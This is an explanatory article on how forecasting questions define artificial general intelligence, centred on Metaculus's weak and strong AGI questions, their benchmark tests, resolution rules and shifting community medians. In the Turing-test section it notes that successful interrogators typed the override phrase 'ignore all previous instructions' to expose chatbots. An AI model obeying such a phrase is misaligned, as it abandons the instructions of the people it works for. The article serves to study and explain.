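# Definitions of artificial general intelligence used in forecasting, and the dispute over Montezuma's Revenge

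## What a forecasting question about AGI has to contain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with abilities roughly as broad as a person's. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ widely, partly because people define the term differently. Two people can agree about every machine that engineers will build over the next ten years and still disagree about which will be the first AGI. Forecasters therefore need to define in advance what would count as AGI if their forecasts are to be judged right or wrong later.

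### Where the term came from

The term spread from a book title. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he "didn't love it tremendously", but he liked the alternatives less, and the book came out under that name in 2005.

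He learned only later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, had used the same three words in 1997. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* discussed how molecular manufacturing and automated weapons production might set off an arms race. By AGI he meant systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. That definition contains two criteria, likeness to the brain and usefulness at work, and a machine could meet one without the other.

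People who use the term loosely are contrasting it with narrow AI. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an explainer from the engineers' professional association, describes the goal as a machine whose competence carries over to arbitrary tasks, whereas a narrow system can do only one task, such as translating or predicting protein structures. The contrast is clear at the extremes but much less clear for large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that some prominent computer scientists think these models already qualify as AGI. Goertzel has reservations about the name because no real system is ever totally general and nobody has a clear idea what intelligence is. Legg and a co-author once collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

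### The parts of a question

The guide *Best practices for question writing* gives "AGI" as an example of a term with too many meanings to forecast. More ordinary words cause the same problem. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* points out that "Will Waymo expand to London?" has no answer until someone decides whether "expand" means a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger. Those three events may be months apart, and the events that different definitions count as AGI can be years apart.

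Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people enter probabilities for future events, deals with this by splitting each question into parts. The headline is the short title. A background section supplies context. The resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide when the question is settled and with what answer, and authors can move the tedious details into fine print. Only the criteria bind: Metaculus' *FAQ* gives them priority wherever they conflict with the background. Moderators also check, under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, that the headline makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the criteria. That check matters a good deal for AGI. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* counts the site's AGI question among its most cited, and a reader who meets the forecast in a news story may see a headline and a date and nothing else. (Whether the forecasters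 themselves read the fine print is a separate matter.)

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* judge criteria with a thought experiment from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. It asks whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" is one of the examples that do poorly on this test, because nobody has said how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. "When will AGI arrive?" also fails, because a clairvoyant who could describe every machine of the 2030s in detail would still have to ask what the questioner meant by "AGI".

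A forecasting question also needs someone to decide the outcome when events do not clearly fit its criteria. On Metaculus, the site's administrators normally decide, and the guidelines now tell question authors not to reserve the decision for themselves. Older questions can differ. One of them, on the first "weakly general" AI system (hereafter "the weak question"), requires a single system to pass four tests, and Metaculus (2023) assigned disputes over it to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing. For questions that might rank in the top 1% by impact, the site can also appoint a Resolution Council of one or more named people who make the final decision.

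Administrators who cannot settle a question resolve it as Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the criteria did not provide for them. Annulment becomes more likely the further into the future a question extends, and the weak question is due to stay open until 2200. A date question normally resolves to the day a system first met the criteria, even if the judges need another year to agree that it did.

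### From many forecasts to one date

On a question of the form "When will X happen?", a forecaster uses sliders to shape a probability curve over possible dates, rather than entering a single date. She can leave some probability beyond the last date on the chart. Metaculus then combines everyone's curves. It takes each person's most recent forecast, numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, so recent forecasts count for more. With 1,700 forecasts standing, the newest 55 or so have half of the total weight, though no single one has much above 1%. By default, the site also withdraws a forecast that its owner hasn't updated for a tenth of the question's lifetime, which is 18 years for a question that runs from 2020 to 2200.

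Newspapers quote the community median, the date by which the combined forecast gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Metaculus also shows the quartiles, the dates by which that chance reaches 25% and 75%. In late October 2025, the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), had a median of 17 October 2027. A stricter Metaculus question, on the first "general" AI system, had a median of June 2033 at the same time. Its quartiles were October 2028 and June 2045, so its 1,800 forecasters together saw a one-in-four chance that a system would meet the strict criteria by the first date, and the same chance that none would by the second.

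In that forecast, the lower quartile is less than five years before the median and the upper quartile is twelve years after it. A median quoted alone does not show this spread or the long tail of later dates. Most AGI forecasts have such a tail, because the event cannot happen in the past but a delay has no natural limit. After 1,516 people had forecast on the weak question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* still showed 1.8% of the probability beyond the year 2200.

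On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if the event happens, and the price serves as the probability. A contract that pays one dollar and trades at 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Metaculus forecasters stake no money and compete for rankings, and in tournaments for prizes. A confident trader can bet more to give their opinion more weight, but Metaculus users don't have that option. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who objects that a bluffer on Metaculus therefore counts as much as an expert. It replies that a median with one vote per user mostly screens out absurd answers, including those from people who would bet a fortune on them.

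### Checkable or faithful

The wording of a question matters more when people bet money on it. Traders on the betting exchange Tradesports once bet on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace by a certain date. North Korea did, but the contract named the US Department of Defense as the confirming source, and the department declined to comment on an intelligence matter. The exchange settled the contract as if there had been no launch.

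Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, uses the case to distinguish two faults. A question is ambiguous if people are unsure how it should resolve, and misaligned if it resolves clearly but on something other than what the asker cared about. Fixing ambiguity tends to cause misalignment, and AGI is close to the worst case. A question writer can require a given score on a given exam, which anybody can check, but a machine might reach that score while remaining useless at most other things. Requiring that a machine do whatever an educated adult can do is much closer to the idea of AGI, but nobody could ever finish checking it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this the trade-off between rigor and relevance.

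AI systems need precise questions as much as people do, even though they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the writer wanted to know whether a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections would succeed, and turned this into the question of whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The AI put the chance at 7%. Most of its reasons were medical or practical, but the 7% partly reflects the risk that a real halving would be hard to demonstrate, because the United States does not routinely count colds.

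There is some evidence that AI systems improve on checkable tests faster than their wider effects grow. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, and overestimated the growth of computing power and research publications. Prieto is wary of concluding from this that machines master well-defined tests faster than they change anything outside them, because some of the other measures had little to do with AI (one tracked supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations) and most of the questions came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT. The evidence is thin, but it points to the most serious risk for a checkable AGI question, which is that machines will pass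 the test well before they have the ability it was supposed to indicate.

A mismatch between a question's criteria and its intent harms different people depending on whether forecasters notice it. If they do, Gil observes, they forecast the literal criteria, and anyone relying on the median gets an accurate answer to the wrong question. If they don't, they forecast the intent and lose points or money when the question resolves literally. Gil suggests that some looseness can even help if a trusted arbiter rules on the question's intent, although forecasters who don't know how the arbiter thinks end up forecasting the ruling instead. Karger and colleagues would rather spread the risk over a portfolio of questions, some easy to resolve but of doubtful relevance and others relevant but hard to resolve. The best-known AGI questions instead combine several checkable tests and require a system to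 pass them all.

### Why the last test sets the date

A mixed list of tests helps to exclude specialised programs. Such a program may pass any one test by some trick, but it is unlikely to pass four tests of different kinds. The drawback is that the question stays open until the last test is passed, so the chance that it resolves by a given year is the chance that all four tests are passed by the end of that year.

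Suppose the chances of passing the four tests by some year are 95%, 95%, 90% and 50%. If the tests are independent, so that news about one would tell a forecaster nothing about the others, the chances multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 ≈ 0.41

Although three of the four tests are almost certain to be passed by the given year, the question will more likely than not still be open then, so its median is later. Nearly all of the doubt comes from the fourth test. Without it, the chance of passing every test would be 81%. Raising the first test from 95% to 100% adds only two percentage points to the chance of passing all four, while raising the fourth from 50% to 95% increases that chance to 77%. Even if the four tests were equally hard and independent, the question's median would be later than each test's, because each test would have to reach 84% before the chance of passing all four reached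 one half.

Real tests are correlated, because faster chips, larger budgets and better training methods help with most of them at once. If machines fail one test, they are therefore more likely to fail others. This raises the joint chance above the 41% for independent tests, but to no more than 50%, the chance of passing the hardest test. If the failures never coincided, their chances of 5%, 5%, 10% and 50% would add up to 70%, leaving a 30% chance of passing all four. The joint chance therefore lies between 30% and 50% whatever the correlation, and between 41% and 50% if progress on one test goes along with progress on the rest.

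The chance of passing every test on a list can be no higher than the chance of passing the least likely one, and it comes closer to that ceiling when the tests have more in common. Karger and colleagues describe experts who chose early indicators of a long-run outcome so that each tracked the outcome closely and the other indicators only weakly. This avoids redundancy among separate questions, but when every test on a list must be passed, weak correlation lowers the joint chance towards the product of the individual chances. The chance of passing by some year also depends on whether anyone runs the tests, because the question stays open if no laboratory tries one of them, even if a machine could pass it.

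### Five ways of settling what counts

Some authors require a single system to pass a fixed list of tests. Others compare machines with people across the range of human mental abilities and set a level that a machine has to reach. Others date AGI to the point when machines could do people's jobs, usually with a condition about cost. For some questions, a company, a panel of experts or a popular vote decides whether AGI has arrived. Some forecasters drop the term and date narrower milestones instead, such as the automation of a particular kind of research.

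## Metaculus's question on weakly general AI and its four tests

Metaculus's question on weakly general AI is the best-known definition of AGI that uses a list of tests. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of Metaculus, opened it in January 2020. Its original title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, did not include the word "weakly". Aguirre wrote the question because existing forecasts varied so widely. In one survey he cited, half of AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. He hoped the Metaculus community could narrow that range considerably.

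Metaculus already had a question about when a machine would match people in one particular adversarial test. Aguirre chose his tests to bring the definition closer to the benchmarks researchers were using, and he accepted that this arguably set a somewhat lower bar.

The approach has strengths he didn't mention. Anyone can check the results, and he chose tasks that he thought a typical college-educated person could complete easily, so a machine that fails one lacks an ordinary human ability. The tests together cover conversation, common sense, math problems read from a page, and learning a game from the screen, so no single test has to measure general intelligence.

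One objection is that passing the tests might not matter much. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, called the forecasts concerning. David Mathers replied in the comments that the criteria don't require a machine to automate labour or scientific research, and that forecasters only presume the benchmarks go along with such abilities. His point is fair, but it counts against Leong's headline more than against the tests.

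### The four tests

The system must "reliably pass" a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots, with a silver medal for any program that could fool half the judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a blog post from May 2023, describes the finals held up to 2018. Each had four judges, four chatbots, four people and four rounds. In each round, each judge questioned one chatbot and one person for 25 minutes, so every chatbot faced 100 minutes of questioning. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then discontinued the contest.

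According to the post, even a perfect chatbot would sometimes lose by chance. Each judge could only guess, so the chatbot would fool at least two of the four judges, and win the medal, in 11 cases out of 16, or 69% of the time. It is therefore hard to say what "reliably" passing would mean.

The second test uses Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. In the standard example, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the machine has to say what "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The pass mark is 90% on a "robust" version of the test, such as Winogrande, or on a comparable set where people score at least 90%. Winogrande contains about 44,000 problems, filtered to remove those that a program could solve from word associations alone.

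In the third test, the system takes the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. It has to reach the 75th percentile of that year's students, which in 2016 was 600 out of 800. It must work from images of the exam pages, and under the original text its training data had to include fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems were allowed if they were arguably distinct from SAT questions. Aguirre's remark about tasks that are easy for a typical college-educated person looks doubtful here, since about three quarters of test-takers score below that level.

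In the last test, the system must learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image, using the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

### One system, not four

Aguirre required a "single unified software system", which rules out four specialised programs behind one menu. The system must be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd sentence, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. He added that he did not mean this as a separate test of introspection, but a system that can describe its own play probably isn't a chatbot with an unconnected game program attached.

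The clause was easy to apply to the game-playing programs of 2020. Engineers trained them by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward signal), and most could not use language. Today's products are harder to classify. A chatbot may pass a calculation to another program, and the software around it (its harness) may store its notes and send it screenshots. At some point this help amounts to a second system, but Aguirre gave no rule for deciding when.

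### How the question would be settled

The question can resolve in two ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets the criteria, or an existing system's developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it can meet them. The second option matters because a company may never run these tests in public. The statement has to concern these criteria, so a general claim to have built AGI would not be enough.

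If people dispute whether a system passes the tests, Aguirre and two experts he chooses vote on it. If they decide that it does, the answer is the date when the system and its capabilities first became public, whether in a talk, press release, paper or other report, however late the vote. They could therefore decide that a system already on sale had met the criteria.

### How the wording has changed

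By March 2023 the question had its current headline, about the first "weakly general" AI system. A copy from that time, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), defines an "AI system" where the original defined "an artificial general intelligence". It also leaves out Aguirre's explanation of why he preferred established benchmarks. The four tests, the unified-system clause and the settlement procedure stayed the same, so forecasters working from the criteria had no reason to change their forecasts. Metaculus now uses the headline "general AI system" for its stricter question.

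A later change did affect the criteria. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data was still in the text in 2024 but was gone by 2026. Metaculus' reason is unclear, but the limit had become almost impossible to apply, because companies train language models on huge amounts of text and seldom disclose what is in it. On *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a prediction market that used the Metaculus criteria, one trader bet that every current model had SAT questions in its training data and that no developer would exclude them just to meet those criteria. Read literally, the limit might have kept the question open for years after machines had mastered the mathematics.

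The limit on practice papers had a purpose. A student prepares for the SAT with a handful of them, and a machine that needs vastly more is arguably less general. An exam written after the model's training would prevent memorisation, but the criterion specifies one from about 2015 to 2020, before any current model was trained. Deleting the limit was also awkward for anyone who had forecast a late date partly because of it. One forecaster had written that they would be very upset to lose points over such a change. Median forecasts from before and after the deletion are for slightly different events.

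### Winograd sentences and SAT mathematics

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as met, all but the game Montezuma's Revenge. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited OpenAI's GPT-3 with the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. The question requires a single system to pass all four tests, so results from three different models don't meet it, though their successors can very likely do what they did.

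The credit for the Winograd test is generous. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 scored 88–90% on the original Winograd sentences, but at best 78% on Winogrande, the robust version that Aguirre named. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on Winogrande in 2023, still slightly below the pass mark. On SAT mathematics, GPT-4 scored 700 points, around the 89th percentile and well above the pass mark. However, OpenAI gave it the questions as text, with images only where a question needed one, and the criterion requires images of the pages. Models have improved so much since then that neither shortfall is likely to delay the question's resolution.

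### Whether a machine has passed the Turing test

The Turing test is much more open to dispute. Mollick credits GPT-4.5 with passing it, which matches a result in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which people talked to a single partner for five minutes and judged whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. The newer experiments followed Turing's original design, also used in the Loebner finals, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine at once and has to choose between them. This is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person.

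Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes and then picked the human. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine half the time. The researchers told some models to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They told others only to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background information. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 new online workers. The added games used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

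The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
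| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators chose it over a real person in 73% of games overall. ELIZA's low scores show that they were not simply guessing. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

These results do not settle the matter, because not every fair Turing test counts. Metaculus' administrators have said that they read the Loebner criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. They cited transcripts of earlier contests, in which judges had tried Winograd sentences on the chatbots. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were lay people, and they mostly did not behave like Loebner judges. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The interrogators who did best said something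 bizarre or typed commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", and an expert would think of both.

It is uncertain how much expertise would help interrogators. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting them. This is some evidence against a large advantage for experts, but knowing about chatbots differs from having practice in exposing them. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for accuracy, letting them practise with feedback and running tests of an hour or more.

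The medal rule makes the answer sensitive to the judges' skill. Suppose four judges decide independently. A chatbot that fools each judge 59% of the time, as GPT-5 did in the 15-minute games, would win silver in about 81% of contests. If expert judges were fooled only 25% of the time, it would win silver in about 26%.

The Loebner post argued in 2023 that the adversarial format made this the hardest of the four tests, because a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. In its writer's experience, even an unpractised judge could usually expose a chatbot in two minutes. Jones and Bergen's results have made that observation out of date, but they did not test what a skilled judge can do with a weak point.

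Some of the things that give a program away have little to do with ability. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the lesser bronze medal in 2018, noted that a program reveals itself by knowing the exact population of Norway. A person would say "no idea". Most commercial chatbots would also refuse a request for help with chemical weapons in a recognisable way. A developer could train or instruct a model to avoid both mistakes, but has less reason to now that there is no medal to win. In September 2021 Metaculus opened a question on the medal itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, and resolved it as Ambiguous the following month.

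Metaculus also asks *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). In October 2025, the median forecast was 10 May 2029, about a year and a half later than the weak question's. The weak question requires an AI to pass all four tests, including the Loebner test, so its forecasters must have thought the Loebner test much easier than the long one, disagreed with the 175 people forecasting the long one, or paid little attention to the Turing test requirement.

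### The forecast since 2020

The Decoder's article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, from about spring 2023, gives the early history of the community median. The later figures come from dated copies of Metaculus' pages.

| Date of snapshot | Median | Quartiles | Time from snapshot to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | 30 years |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | – | 20 years |
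| About spring 2023 | January 2026 | – | under 3 years |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | 21 months |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | 24 months |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | – | 25 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | 24 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 10 months |

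Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, the median forecast moved nearly 17 years closer. The Decoder attributed this to advances in AI, especially in language models, which surely explain most of it. The number of forecasters had also grown, from about 20 at the start to 747. On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Leong found the median only a little over two years away. One commenter wondered why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft researchers had already seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald answered that the question was really about its specific resolution criteria, not weak AGI.

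The expected date kept receding for the next three years. In May 2023 the community still gave a 25% chance that a system would pass all four tests by July 2024, which the Loebner post described as hard to imagine. No system did. The median moved from January 2026 to April 2027, as shown on Anthony Aguirre's question page in August 2025, and then to June 2028 on the Metaculus page of 20 June 2026. It was roughly two years away for most of that time. Some slippage is normal, because each year without a qualifying system removes the earliest dates from the forecast. But this median receded by nearly a year every year, which means that forecasters saw little sign of systems getting closer to passing the remaining tests, even as language models improved quickly at almost everything else.

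The community's record on AI gives some reason for caution. In the same 2023 discussion, Vasco Grilo reported its Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A year before resolution, the community scored 0.145 across 334 questions on all subjects but 0.254 on the 13 about AI, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. However, 13 questions is a very small sample, and the score applies to yes-or-no questions, not to dates.

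The latest snapshot of the Metaculus page, from 26 October 2026, breaks the pattern, with a median of 3 September 2027, more than nine months earlier than in June. The question was still open. The lower quartile was 23 September 2026, a month before the snapshot, so the community gave at least a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system was already public but had not yet been recognized. This forecast is coherent because the question resolves to the date when the system became public, and people now dispute whether a language model has already met the game criterion.

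## Metaculus's stricter AGI question and the tests modelled on it

Within months, commenters complained that Aguirre's four tests fell short of what people usually mean by AGI, and one thought the tests would not even be close without Montezuma's Revenge. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, drafted a stricter question and asked other users for comments. It opened on 23 August 2020 as Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020; hereafter "the strong question").

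Aguirre had wanted tasks that a typical college-educated person would find easy. The strong question requires only that at least some humans can complete its tasks, so they can be much harder. It still requires one system to pass every test, but it lengthens the Turing test, replaces the SAT and the Winograd sentences with expert-level questions and programming problems, adds a physical task, and drops Montezuma's Revenge.

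The current list cannot be exactly the one Barnett opened with, because two of its tests came out later. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the knowledge test in September 2020 and the programming problems in May 2021.

### What the system has to do

The play-money prediction market Manifold has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which gives the criteria in full. The system must "reliably pass" a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files, as they would in a messaging app. Judges must be instructed to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to unmask the machine. This removes the main doubt about the weak question's Loebner criterion, which doesn't say how hostile the judges have to be. However, the criteria don't include a pass mark. A single demonstration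 is also enough if Metaculus' administrators think the test was well designed, which is hard to reconcile with "reliably".

Nobody seems to have run such a test on a current model. In September 2026 the AGI Society, a research association, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed over the years. Its report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted an eighth of the required two hours, and their interrogators could send only text. Their results make a pass look possible, but a determined judge would have far more chances to find a weakness in two hours.

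Barnett later supplied the missing pass mark in a different question. He also commented on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, a blog post that had quoted his earlier criteria, calling them out of date and offering the long, informed, adversarial Turing test as a clearer definition of AGI. The judges and the human participants must all have expert knowledge of AI and its failings. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the people. With five people taking part, this means at least half of the judges must not rank it last. A machine indistinguishable from the people would avoid last place with five judges in six, so a machine could pass while being noticeably less convincing than the average person.

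The strong question's knowledge criterion requires a system to average at least 90% across the subjects of MMLU, a test by Hendrycks and colleagues. MMLU has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that specialists would score about 90% if each answered only in their own field, so probably no single person could meet this criterion, even though the question stipulates that some humans can. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and by September 2024 the company reported a score above the threshold, 92%, for its o1 model.

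Manifold's copy also requires at least 75% in every subject, which is much harder. A model that scored 60% in one subject and 91% in the other 56 would average just over 90% and still fail. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they sampled for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), so even a model with perfect knowledge of virology might have scored below 75%. Metaculus has since removed the subject minimum. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from 15 March 2026, includes the 90% average but no minimum for each subject. The change was sensible, but it made the event that people were forecasting easier to achieve.

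For programming, the system must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of coding exercises, as measured by "top-1 strict accuracy". "Top-1" means the model submits only one program per problem, and "strict" means that program must pass every test case. When Hendrycks and colleagues released APPS in 2021, the best model they tried solved fewer than 1% of the interview-level problems by this measure.

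Today's leading models can very likely solve most of these APPS problems, but developers now report scores on harder tests, such as Terminal-Bench. Somebody would have to run APPS to show that a model reaches 90%. The automatic checks in APPS would also have to be good enough for a flawless programmer to reach that score, because a correct program can fail if a problem allows several correct outputs and its test cases list only one.

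### The model car

The system must also have general robotic capabilities. Given suitable hardware and instructions written for people, it must autonomously assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a 1970s Formula One car, or something equivalent. The criteria set no time limit, don't specify a robot, and require only one satisfactory build.

This is difficult because such kits have many small parts and take a hobbyist many hours to build. The robot has to handle screws and flexible cables, follow diagrams, and notice when an earlier piece is blocking a later one. No company appears to have shown a robot doing this by late 2026. Of the four criteria, this criterion is the most likely to delay the question's resolution, followed by the Turing test.

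One argument for a physical test is that people use much of their intelligence to act in the world. Gubrud's 1997 definition already included industrial and military operations, and a machine that cannot do plumbing or nursing lacks a large part of the human range. The model car is also the only test on the list that involves a long project, in which early mistakes matter later. A coding exercise is short, and even the Turing test ends after two hours.

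The opposing argument is that a system could automate all desk work, including that of accountants, programmers and lawyers, with enormous economic effects, and the strong question would still stay open because no robot could thread a cable through a chassis. People do not usually count dexterity as part of general intelligence in humans. A paralysed engineer who can talk someone else through the assembly understands the task as well as anyone. The criteria partly address this objection by letting the system have whatever actuators it needs, but it still has to control them, and fine motor control may be the hardest part.

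Both arguments have merit, and the choice between them depends on what the forecast is for. Someone planning for the loss of office jobs should not wait until a robot can assemble the model car. Someone who wants to know when machines could run factories without people needs some physical test, but assembling one model car is weak evidence of general robotic ability, because a developer could train a robot on that kit and little else. A commenter on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* prefers the Wozniak test, in which a robot enters a random American home and makes coffee with the machine it finds there. It is much harder to train a robot for an unfamiliar kitchen. Barnett's later definition does not include a robotics test.

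### How the strong question can resolve

The strong question resolves on the first of three events: a demonstration, a credible statement by the system's developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The first two also resolve the weak question, but there a similar committee only settles disputes. In the strong question, the committee could in principle resolve the question before any system has assembled the required model car. The rule for dating the answer is the same in both.

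The strong question also keeps the requirement for a single unified system, which is harder to apply to robotics. An engineer might use a language model to read the instructions and plan the steps, and a separately trained network to move the robot's fingers. That could count as one system or as two specialised ones working together.

Announcements by AI companies can blur the same distinction. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society pointed out that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra had produced the proof, and that Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of OpenAI's capabilities than of Astra's.

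### Whether a system that cannot learn could pass

Others complain that the strong question is too weak. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* suggests that a rigid model, unable to create new capabilities for itself, might pass. Its creator proposes to look at the system that eventually resolves the question and ask whether any fundamental limitation stops it from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war, or whether it only needs more computing power and resources. The market gave a 76% chance that the creator would find it absurd to call that system AGI, but only seven people had traded, so the figure means very little.

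The complaint is correct about the text, since none of the tests requires a system to get better at something unfamiliar. A model could acquire everything it needs in training, including facts for MMLU, algorithms for APPS, conversation for the judges and even the motor skills to assemble the model car. The weak question is more demanding in this respect, because its system has to learn Montezuma's Revenge within a fixed amount of play. Another commenter on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* would define AGI entirely by the ability to learn, because babies know almost nothing and people become capable by adapting to the world.

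The gap may not matter in practice. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal and rules without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. A system able to pass the strong question will probably learn at least as quickly as a person within a session. Whether it will keep what it learns, as a new employee does, is less certain. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

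A question could instead drop the list and ask for the general ability directly. *Forecasting AGI* describes a Manifold question that defines AGI as able to perform any intellectual task a human can, including learning quickly and from experience. The writer concedes that this definition is more subjective but finds it closer to what AGI means. It would exclude the rigid model, but someone would have to judge what "any intellectual task" covers.

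### A tournament without the robot

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute adapted the strong question for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on shorter-run questions) and 89 experts discussed long-run risks in teams. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

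The tournament's AGI question, on the date of "advanced AI", kept the two-hour adversarial Turing test, the test of expert knowledge and the APPS problems. It restored a test of learning by replacing the physical task, the model car, with Montezuma's Revenge, which the system must learn in at most 100 hours of play. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, considers these criteria stronger than the weak question's.

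The superforecasters' median answer was 2060, and they were 90% confident that the date would fall between 2035 and 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. Nine of the experts specialised in AI, and their median was also 2046. Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered the question.

According to the teams' summaries, the main disagreement was over how much weight to give the previous two years. A few people had medians within a decade because they extrapolated from recent language models. One team thought that continued progress at that pace could satisfy the Turing test requirement within ten years. Others gave more weight to AI's 75-year history of optimistic predictions that had not come true.

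When the tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, Metaculus' median for the strong question was 2040. The superforecasters' answer was twenty years later, although their criteria included no robotics task. Unless they thought playing an Atari game was harder than assembling a model Ferrari, the difference came from who was forecasting rather than from the criteria.

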